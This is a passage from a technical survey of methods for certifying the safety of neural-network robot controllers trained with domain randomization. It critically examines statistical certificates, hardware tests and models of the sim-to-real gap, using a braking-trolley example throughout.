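The tests use $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, for which 459 consecutive passes are enough under the formula for fresh tests. The result is a statistical certificate for starting states drawn uniformly from the final ellipsoid. That ellipsoid was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart and pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

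If these are ratios of volumes, as the method's objective suggests, they differ mainly because the cart and pole has four state dimensions and the quadrotor has twelve. In both cases, the ellipsoid would have become about 57% wider per dimension on average.

The ratios also compare an ellipsoid from a proof about a linear model with a larger one from tests in a nonlinear simulator. Up to 1% of the starting states in the larger ellipsoid may fail. Curcio and colleagues don't report how far the linear controller's ellipsoid could have grown under the same tests, so the ratios don't show how much of the gain comes from the neural network.

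The 1% bound for the enlarged quadrotor region doesn't apply to the original ellipsoid alone, which makes up only 0.45% (1/224) of that region. A policy could fail from every state in the original ellipsoid and still meet the bound. The study reports passing tests on both regions, and a team that uses the method should test its final policy on both.

Repeated testing weakens the certificate slightly, because the stated $\delta$ does not account for earlier failed rounds. Using slightly more tests in each later round, as described earlier, would fix this.

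For comparison, Curcio and colleagues trained four policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and domain randomization. The table shows how often each policy broke a safety limit in simulation.

| Policy | Cart and pole, original region | Cart and pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
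| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with penalties for unsafe states | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These differences were not visible in the average returns during training, which had levelled off at similar values for all four SAC policies. On the cart and pole, the worst return of plain SAC in the original region was 7.62, while the return of Curr-ES never fell below 452.55.

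However, Curr-ES had two advantages in this comparison. Its training set included the failures from earlier tests, whereas the SAC policies had no such feedback. Curr-ES also used far more computation, taking 2.46 hours on 1,000 processor cores for the cart and pole, while SAC took about 4 hours on one faster core. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the tests inside the training loop.

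The certified region covers starting states. One variant, Curr-ES-R, also adds random noise to every observation and action, and its certificate includes that noise. Both variants keep masses and frictions fixed. A team could include them in the certificate by drawing a mass and a friction for each run and letting the algorithm widen those ranges too. The number of tests per round would stay the same, but the policy would be harder to train.

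### Widening until the critics agree

None of these methods checks whether the real machine lies inside the range. UARL, the method in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, uses recorded data from the machine to test whether the training range is wide enough. It trains several critics, networks that each predict the return, to be accurate on data from the current range and to give predictions away from the training targets on data from a slightly wider one. If their predictions for the recorded data differ widely, the machine probably behaves unlike the simulations in the current range. The algorithm then widens the range, retrains and checks again. It stops when the variance of the predictions falls below a threshold based on runs inside the training range.

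For ANYmal, the four-legged robot, the data came from ten runs of the real robot under a safe default controller. When training varied the added body mass between −1 and 1 kg, the critics' estimates differed too much. With −3 to 3 kg the estimates agreed, so the algorithm stopped before reaching the simulator's default range of −5 to 5 kg. The experimenters widened the friction range the same way. UARL randomizes only one parameter at a time, so these checks don't cover heavy robots on slippery ground.

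Agreement among the critics shows only that the data resemble their training data, but the paper calls this check verification and describes the second result as certifying the policy as safe. For example, the 1.19 kg trolley is inside its training range, so good critics would make similar predictions about it. The variance would be low even if they all correctly predicted that the trolley hits the barrier.

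The theory behind the check also has a gap. One proposition states that whenever the machine's parameters lie outside the training range, the true returns must differ by an amount proportional to the distance. This can't be true of every parameter. For example, changing a robot's colour doesn't affect its return unless the policy uses a camera. The assumptions only set upper limits on how fast rewards and movements can change, which doesn't imply that they change at all.

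In simulation, lower variance went with higher returns on the target as the range of masses grew. UARL therefore gives a useful estimate of whether the range is wide enough, which the other methods don't attempt. It does not prove that the controller is safe at any particular mass or friction in that range.

### Several policies for one range

If one policy can't handle the whole range, a team can divide it among several. Ikemoto did this for the pendulum whose mass ranges from 0.1 to 2.0 and damping from 0 to 2.0. Three expert policies each trained on one plant, with mass and damping (0.1, 1.0), (2.0, 0) and (2.0, 2.0). The controller applies a weighted average of their actions:

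$$u = w_1\,\pi_1(x) + w_2\,\pi_2(x) + w_3\,\pi_3(x)$$

Every five control steps, an algorithm compares the pendulum's actual movement with the movement each of the three simulated plants predicts, and gives more weight to the plants that predict it well. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Ikemoto tested the controller on a grid of 380 plants, starting each test with the pendulum hanging down. The controller reached the required total reward on all of them. A single policy trained with domain randomization did not, even when it received the true mass and damping as inputs. The tests did not cover plants between the grid points or other starting states, and Ikemoto states that the method does not guarantee stability.

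The weights don't always identify the plant. For example, no mixture of the three simulated plants moves like a light pendulum without damping, so the algorithm can only find the closest mixture. The good results there show only that the controller did well in those particular tests, not that it found the right parameters.

Suppose a verifier had certified each expert for part of the range. If the team measures the plant accurately enough and chooses one expert before the run, that expert's proof still applies. Switching during the run may hand control to an expert in a state that its proof doesn't cover. Alternating between two controllers can even make a plant unstable when each would bring it to rest on its own.

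Neither proof applies to a weighted average of the experts' outputs. One expert might steer left around an obstacle and another right, and the average would then go straight into it.

A proof for Ikemoto's controller would therefore have to include the rule that updates the weights, with the weights, or the sums used to compute them, as extra states. Treating the weights as an arbitrary disturbance would be simpler, but the proof would then have to cover runs in which the wrong expert dominates the output throughout. The claim being proved would then be false, because each expert performs well only on plants similar to its own.

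In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) designed a form of switching that preserves a proof. They divide the state space into pieces and the possible controllers into groups. For each piece and each group, they use reachability analysis to find every piece that the plant could enter next. This shows which groups are safe in which pieces, and they exclude any piece with no safe group from the permitted starting states. They then train a separate network for each remaining piece. If an update takes a network's weights outside the safe group, the algorithm moves them back.

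Switching is harmless here because the analysis covers every controller in the safe group before training begins, and the network for each piece belongs to such a group. Reaching the goal is not guaranteed in advance and needs a separate check. If that check fails, Sun and Shoukry can retrain only the networks responsible. Their switching depends on the state, which the controller observes. Switching on an unknown mass would require estimating it, and the proof would have to allow for estimation errors.

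| Method | What the check covers | How the range changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on reachable sets | Starting states | Fixed, or shrinks to a target size | Proof if the final check passes |
| Lyapunov training with splitting | Starting states, estimation errors in some cases | A loss term enlarges the certified region | Proof for all future time if the final check passes |
| Curr-ES | Starting states, noise in one variant | Grows along one axis after each passed test | Statistical certificate |
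| UARL | Recorded data from the real machine | Grows until the critics agree | Estimate |
| Blended experts | Grid of masses and dampings | Fixed | Test results |
| Local networks | Pieces of the state space | Unsafe pieces drop out | Proof of safety |

### Certifying and retraining the trolley

A team can also alternate between ordinary randomized training and a separate verifier. With the trolley, whose mass lies between 0.8 and 1.2 kg, one round would go as follows:

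1. Verify the mass interval piece by piece. With a gain of 2, every piece up to 1.18 kg passes, as before.
2. Simulate some masses from the piece that failed. The 1.2 kg trolley hits the barrier, so the failure is real. If no simulated run had failed, the team should have tried tighter bounds or smaller pieces before changing the policy.
3. Retrain with more draws from the failed piece. Uniform sampling takes only 5% of its draws from there, and the team could raise this to half.
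4. Verify all the pieces again, including those that passed before.

The last step is necessary because retraining changes the policy everywhere. Shi and colleagues note that further training can create counterexamples in boxes that had already passed verification.

The trolley's controller has only one number to retrain, the gain $k$. The trolley travels $m/k$ metres before it stops, so at the maximum mass of 1.2 kg it stays within 0.59 m if $k$ is at least 2.034. Raising the gain to 2.04 is therefore enough to certify the whole interval from 0.8 to 1.2 kg.

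Now add a second requirement. The trolley must come to rest at least 0.40 m along the track, perhaps to clear a doorway. Together, the two requirements are

$$0.40\,k \ \le\ m \ \le\ 0.59\,k$$

With a gain of 2, the certified interval is still 0.8 to 1.18 kg. Retraining to a gain of 2.04 lets the heavy trolleys pass, but those below 0.816 kg now stop in the doorway. No fixed gain works for every mass, because the lightest trolley needs a gain of at most 2 and the heaviest needs at least 2.034. With a neural network, the team would have no formula for these limits and would only see different pieces of the interval fail in each round.

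At that point the team can keep the gain at 2, weigh every trolley before use, and exclude the masses that fail. If the scale can be wrong by 0.01 kg, only trolleys with a reading of 1.17 kg or less are certain to be within the certified interval. The team could also drop the heavier masses from training so that they no longer influence the policy.

Otherwise, the team can use two gains. A gain of 2 is certified from 0.8 to 1.18 kg and a gain of 2.2 from 0.88 to 1.298 kg, so the intervals overlap by 0.3 kg. If the team uses the lower gain for readings up to 1.03 kg, the middle of the overlap, and the higher gain above that, every trolley in the original range is safe even if the scale is wrong by up to 0.15 kg.

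That proof requires the gain to be chosen before the trolley moves. If the controller instead starts with equal weights on the two gains and works out the mass from the motion, a 0.8 kg trolley brakes with a gain of 2.1 for the first tenth of a second. Even if the controller then switches straight to the correct gain of 2, the trolley stops after 0.395 m, half a centimetre short of clearing the doorway.

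## What happens on hardware

A training range and a certified interval both describe a model, and the real machine can fall outside that model in two ways. One of its constants may lie outside the interval, for example when a trolley certified for masses from 0.8 to 1.18 kg picks up a load and weighs 1.3 kg. The machine may also behave in a way that no values of the listed constants can reproduce, because its frame flexes, a wheel wears down, a sensor cuts out or a laser beam reflects off a shiny door.

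A single lost braking command shows this with the trolley. At 1 kg and a starting speed of 1 m/s, the trolley normally keeps 80% of its speed at each step and stops after 0.50 m. If the first command never reaches the brake, the trolley rolls at full speed for one step, which adds 0.10 m, and it hits the barrier at 0.59 m. No constant mass makes a trolley keep all of its speed in one step and 80% in the next, so the proof would not have covered this case even with a wider mass interval.

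A certificate guarantees that the closed loop is safe if the plant obeys the model with parameters in the interval. If that condition fails, the loop may be safe or unsafe. For example, a 0.9 kg trolley that loses its first command still stops in time, after 0.55 m, but the certificate does not imply this.

A randomized policy can also work outside its training range, because feedback responds to the measured state regardless of what caused it. Training on many plants tends to produce a policy that tolerates errors, and a randomized parameter sometimes stands in for an effect the simulator lacks. For example, HiFAR's robot got up with a torso 80% heavier than nominal, although training covered increases of only up to 20%. Only tests can show how far this tolerance extends.

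### A racing car and its laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks and then tested them on a physical car, a small racer that had to take a right-angled turn in a hallway. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. Each network received 21 distances ten times a second and set the steering angle, while the throttle stayed constant.

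The proof fixed the car's constants at single measured values and let the starting position vary within a strip 20 cm wide. The car had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. The verifier, Verisig, also needed a LiDAR model to calculate, from the car's position, how far each ray travels before it hits a wall. When a ray could hit either of two walls, Verisig had to analyze both cases. To keep the bounds tight, the team cut the strip into pieces of 0.5 cm, or 0.2 cm for the harder networks.

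A full scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig verified ten of the 12 networks with 21 rays. For one of the larger ones, each of the 40 pieces took 6.4 hours on average, or more than ten days of processor time in total. With 41 rays, Verisig handled one of two networks, though 2 of its 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. It verified none of the networks with 61 rays.

The team then drove all 12 of the 21-ray networks, ten times each, in two hallways with the same dimensions as the model. They had covered most of the reflective surfaces in one hallway. The last two rows of the table group the same runs by training algorithm.

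| Networks | Runs without a collision, surfaces covered | Runs without a collision, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Reflections caused the crashes. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. The LiDAR model was otherwise accurate, with more than 90% of the non-reflected rays within 5 cm of the prediction.

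Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving in the covered hallway. The verified networks usually drove safely there, where the model was roughly right, but the unverified networks did too. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that verification identified the safer networks. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety better than verification did. One verified network crashed in all ten runs there, while one unverified network completed eight. The scoring would also count a run as safe if it passed 0.1 m from a wall, even though that breaks the verified requirement.

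The team reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn. Four networks then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In ten real runs each, these networks had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 respectively. Training a network to cope with missing rays was harder. Randomizing the starting conditions and measurement noise did not achieve this, probably because a missing ray can change a reading by metres rather than centimetres. The team suggests recurrent networks, which could detect a sudden jump but are also harder to verify.

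### A cart that broke its wheel

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) use one policy to swing up a hanging pendulum by driving a motorized cart along a track, and a second policy to balance it. The balancing policy, trained on one fixed model without randomization, worked on the hardware and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The first swing-up policy, also trained on a fixed model, broke one of the cart's plastic wheels in about two seconds, after the motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds and the cart slipped.

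The simulator's equations have no term for a slipping wheel, so no choice of masses, damping or motor constants would have revealed this. Xu and Tran passed the controller's output through a low-pass filter instead of changing the ranges. At each step of 0.01 seconds, the filtered voltage moves a thirtieth of the way towards the requested one, so it can change by at most 0.67 volts. The filter keeps the cart in conditions where a model without slip is roughly right, which would also make a certificate more relevant to the rig.

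They then trained filtered policies with different ranges. In the randomized setups below, the ranges started at zero and widened during training.

| Randomized in training | Simulated swing-ups under the strongest noise | On the rig |
|---|---|---|
| Three motor constants, ±5% | 100 of 100 | Works |
| Same three and the hinge damping, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Fails |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Fails |
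| Nothing (two policies) | 82 and 83 of 100 | Fails |

The successful ranges were very narrow. In the model's equations, they change the motor force per volt by 5%, the damping on the cart by about 6% and the effective moving mass by 0.5%. The policy trained on these ranges typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum upright and stable. With one of the policies trained on all parameters, the pendulum was still swinging after 200 seconds.

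The experiment can't show that narrow ranges transfer better, because the setups differ in more than range width. One randomized three constants, with ranges that reached full width after 100 episodes, and the other randomized four, with ranges that reached full width after 500. The 5% setup also has no matching run without randomization, because its settings were fixed in the code. Xu and Tran describe their evidence as coming from a limited campaign.

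Simulated reward did not help in choosing a policy. The policy with the highest average reward in the study was trained with four constants randomized at full width from the start, and it never got the pendulum upright in 100 simulated runs.

### What the Jackal's safety rate measures

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy to drive a simulated wheeled robot between eight round obstacles. They then ran it on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout. The policy receives 20 LiDAR distances, the goal's position and a few other inputs, and sets the forward and turning speeds. Training limited the number of steps the robot spent too close to an obstacle, averaged over the worst tenth of episodes.

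After training, they calculated a "safety rate" from the states that the robot had visited:

1. Allow an error of up to 0.01 in each input, and use Taylor models to bound the two outputs.
2. Take the lowest, middle and highest value of each output, which gives nine combinations.
3. Simulate the robot's motion for one control interval with each combination. The state passes if the robot always stays more than 0.4 m from the obstacles.

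The safety rate is the share of states that pass. The method proves only the bounds in step 1, which apply to the policy's outputs at one state. The rest is a sampled test, and He and colleagues say it is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. They chose the error of 0.01 to match a noise setting in the training algorithm, not from measurements of the Jackal's LiDAR.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot, 500 trials |
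|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| States that passed, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| States that passed, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Collisions became almost five times as common, with about 40 in 500 trials, yet the safety rate rose slightly. The rate seems to have held steady because collisions barely affect it. A robot spends most of a run away from the obstacle it finally hits, so 91% of the states passed even in runs that ended in a collision. Those runs made up 8% of the total and lowered the overall rate by less than one point. He and colleagues instead take the steady rate as a sign that the policy keeps its verified margins on hardware.

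The test also assumes that the robot carries out each command exactly, so it doesn't account for the actuation delays that He and colleagues name as one reason for the lower success. The safety rate didn't track collisions closely in simulation either. An ordinary TD3 policy collided in 15% of runs and a policy trained with a penalty on cost collided in 4%, but the ordinary policy had the higher safety rate, 98.4% against 97.4%. A closed-loop certificate would have to compute the set of possible positions at each step from the set at the previous step, taking into account how the robot responds to its commands.

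### Enlarging the model until it contains the recordings

To apply a certificate to a machine, the engineer needs evidence that the model includes the machine's behaviour. For the powertrain, Yonezawa and colleagues bound the mismatch between plant and model partly by assuming that the parameters lie in the randomization ranges. Their policy ran successfully on a test bench without further tuning, but this doesn't show that the mismatch stayed within its bound.

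Reachset-conformant identification starts from recordings of the machine. For each recorded run $m$, the engineer takes the starting state and the inputs, and computes the set $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ of outputs that the model allows at time $t$. As *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines it, the model is reachset conformant if every measured output $y_m(t)$ lies in its set:

$$y_m(t) \in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \quad \text{for every recorded run } m \text{ and every time } t$$

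The method looks for the sets of disturbances and measurement errors that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing the measurements. Without minimizing size, a huge disturbance set would trivially meet the containment requirement. When the model is linear and the sets are zonotopes, the search is a linear program. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) presents a more general method that adapts the model's parameters together with the uncertainty sets.

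Suppose an engineer starts one trolley three times at 1 m/s and measures 0.78, 0.80 and 0.81 m/s after the first step. Several models contain these readings:

- The mass lies between 0.909 and 1.053 kg, with no disturbance. Every such trolley stops within 0.53 m, so the barrier is safe for all time.
- The mass is 1 kg, and a disturbance changes the speed by up to 0.02 m/s at every step. This model allows a trolley that creeps along at 0.1 m/s for ever, so the proof lasts only 15 steps.

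The recordings alone are not enough to choose between the two models. The three readings come from the same trolley, so a varying mass is an unlikely cause. Runs at low speed would be more informative, because from 0.1 m/s the first model allows next speeds between 0.078 and 0.081 m/s, while the second allows speeds between 0.06 and 0.10 m/s.

A disturbance range wide enough to contain every error can make a proof impossible. In the step where the braking command is lost, the 1 kg trolley is 0.2 m/s faster than the model predicts. If the disturbance can add 0.2 m/s at every step, the model allows a trolley that never slows down, and no proof is possible. A better approach is to model lost commands separately and limit how many can occur.

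Reachset conformance checks each moment separately. A trolley recorded at 1, 0.81 and 0.632 m/s fits the model with masses from 0.909 to 1.053 kg at both steps, although no single mass produces both readings. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that the machine avoids a forbidden region. Properties that compare different moments of one run can require a stronger relation, such as trace conformance, in which the model must be able to produce each recorded run as a whole. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three such relations. It also notes that reachset conformance is useful for large systems because conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole.

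The recordings have to include the conditions the new policy will create. If Xu and Tran had identified their cart from gentle movements, every run would have fit a model without slip, and the first swing-up policy would still have broken the wheel.

### Bounding the gap for each state and input

In the second trolley model, the same disturbance applies at every speed. If the disturbance is instead at most 2% of the current speed, the trolley keeps at most 82% of its speed at each step and stops within 0.56 m. This modified model also contains the three readings, and it allows a proof that holds for all time.

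A simulation-gap function is a bound of this kind. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compare a simple model $f$ with a target system $\hat f$ and look for a function $\gamma$ that bounds the difference in each coordinate of the next state:

$$|\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \ \le\ \gamma_i(x,u) \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and inputs } u$$

They start both systems from the same grid of states, apply the same inputs for one step and fit $\gamma$ to the differences. To cover the states between grid points, they add a Lipschitz allowance $L\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point. They describe the result as 100% correct, although they estimate $L$ only from samples.

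The target system in these studies is a detailed simulator assumed to be close to reality. In a PyBullet pendulum simulation, a controller designed with the gap function kept the pendulum inside the permitted region, while one designed on the simple model alone let it leave.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the fitted formula with a neural network, which can follow the true gap more closely. But a function that can change quickly needs a larger allowance between grid points. For a robot that moves at most 0.3 m per step, this allowance alone came to 0.17 m. Data collection and fitting took about a day and a half.

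Simulators with random noise need a different version of the gap function, because the same state and input can lead to different next states. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026), a controller based on the older gap function steered a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new version averages 1,000 repetitions for each state and input and bounds the gap between the model and the true mean. The redesigned controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and its stated guarantee is 95.95%.

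That percentage applies to the expected, or average, trajectory, which can miss an obstacle that individual runs hit. The underlying inequality also covers only one state and input at a time, whereas a trajectory passes through many. Putting the printed variances into the study's own formula gives about 57%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence about individual runs. They show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of runs from that starting point collide.

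The size of the bound is also a problem. The TurtleBot can drive at most 0.01 m in one step, but the gap function allows an error of 0.112 m. A controller designed for the worst case would have to handle a disturbance about eleven times as large as the robot's own movement. It is hard to see how any controller could guarantee obstacle avoidance under those conditions, even though the simulated runs went well.

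Measuring such a function on hardware would be even harder. At the stated spacing, a cubic grid for the TurtleBot has about 13 million states. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions, the measurement would take almost six trillion steps, or nearly 1,900 years of driving. The reported 8.7 hours of data collection don't fit these numbers, so the experiment may have used fewer points. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work. Robots that make contact with their surroundings pose a further problem because they may have no finite $L$.

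### One measured set for training and proof

| Method | Data | Output | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset-conformant identification | Recorded runs with their inputs and starting states | Model parameters, sets of disturbances and measurement errors | The recorded runs |
| Simulation-gap function | One-step comparisons on a dense grid of states and inputs | Error bound for each state and input | The whole region, if $L$ is right |
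| Gap function for noisy targets | The same, with many repetitions | Bound on the error of the mean | The expected behaviour, with a stated confidence |

Either kind of output could define both the training range and the certified set, but as a set of disturbances rather than an interval for mass or friction. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which uses the method of Lützow and Althoff to screen control problems before reinforcement learning, represents all the identified uncertainty of a cart-pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor this way. A simulator could draw a new disturbance from the set at every step, and a verifier could allow any disturbance in it. The engineer would still have to choose a distribution over the set for training.

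If the mass is unknown but constant, the engineer can model it as an extra state instead of as part of the disturbance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* mentions methods that also identify the set of starting states, which would then include an interval for the mass. The proof would cover the identified sets. Training could draw one mass per episode and a new disturbance at each step, from those sets or perhaps from somewhat wider ranges.

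The engineer can use new recordings to test whether those sets are large enough, by running the finished policy on the machine under supervision and checking each run against the model's reachable sets. If 459 independent runs all stay inside the reachable sets, the formula for fresh tests gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs under the same conditions would leave them. If a run leaves the reachable sets, the certificate doesn't cover the machine as it is, even if nothing went wrong in that run.
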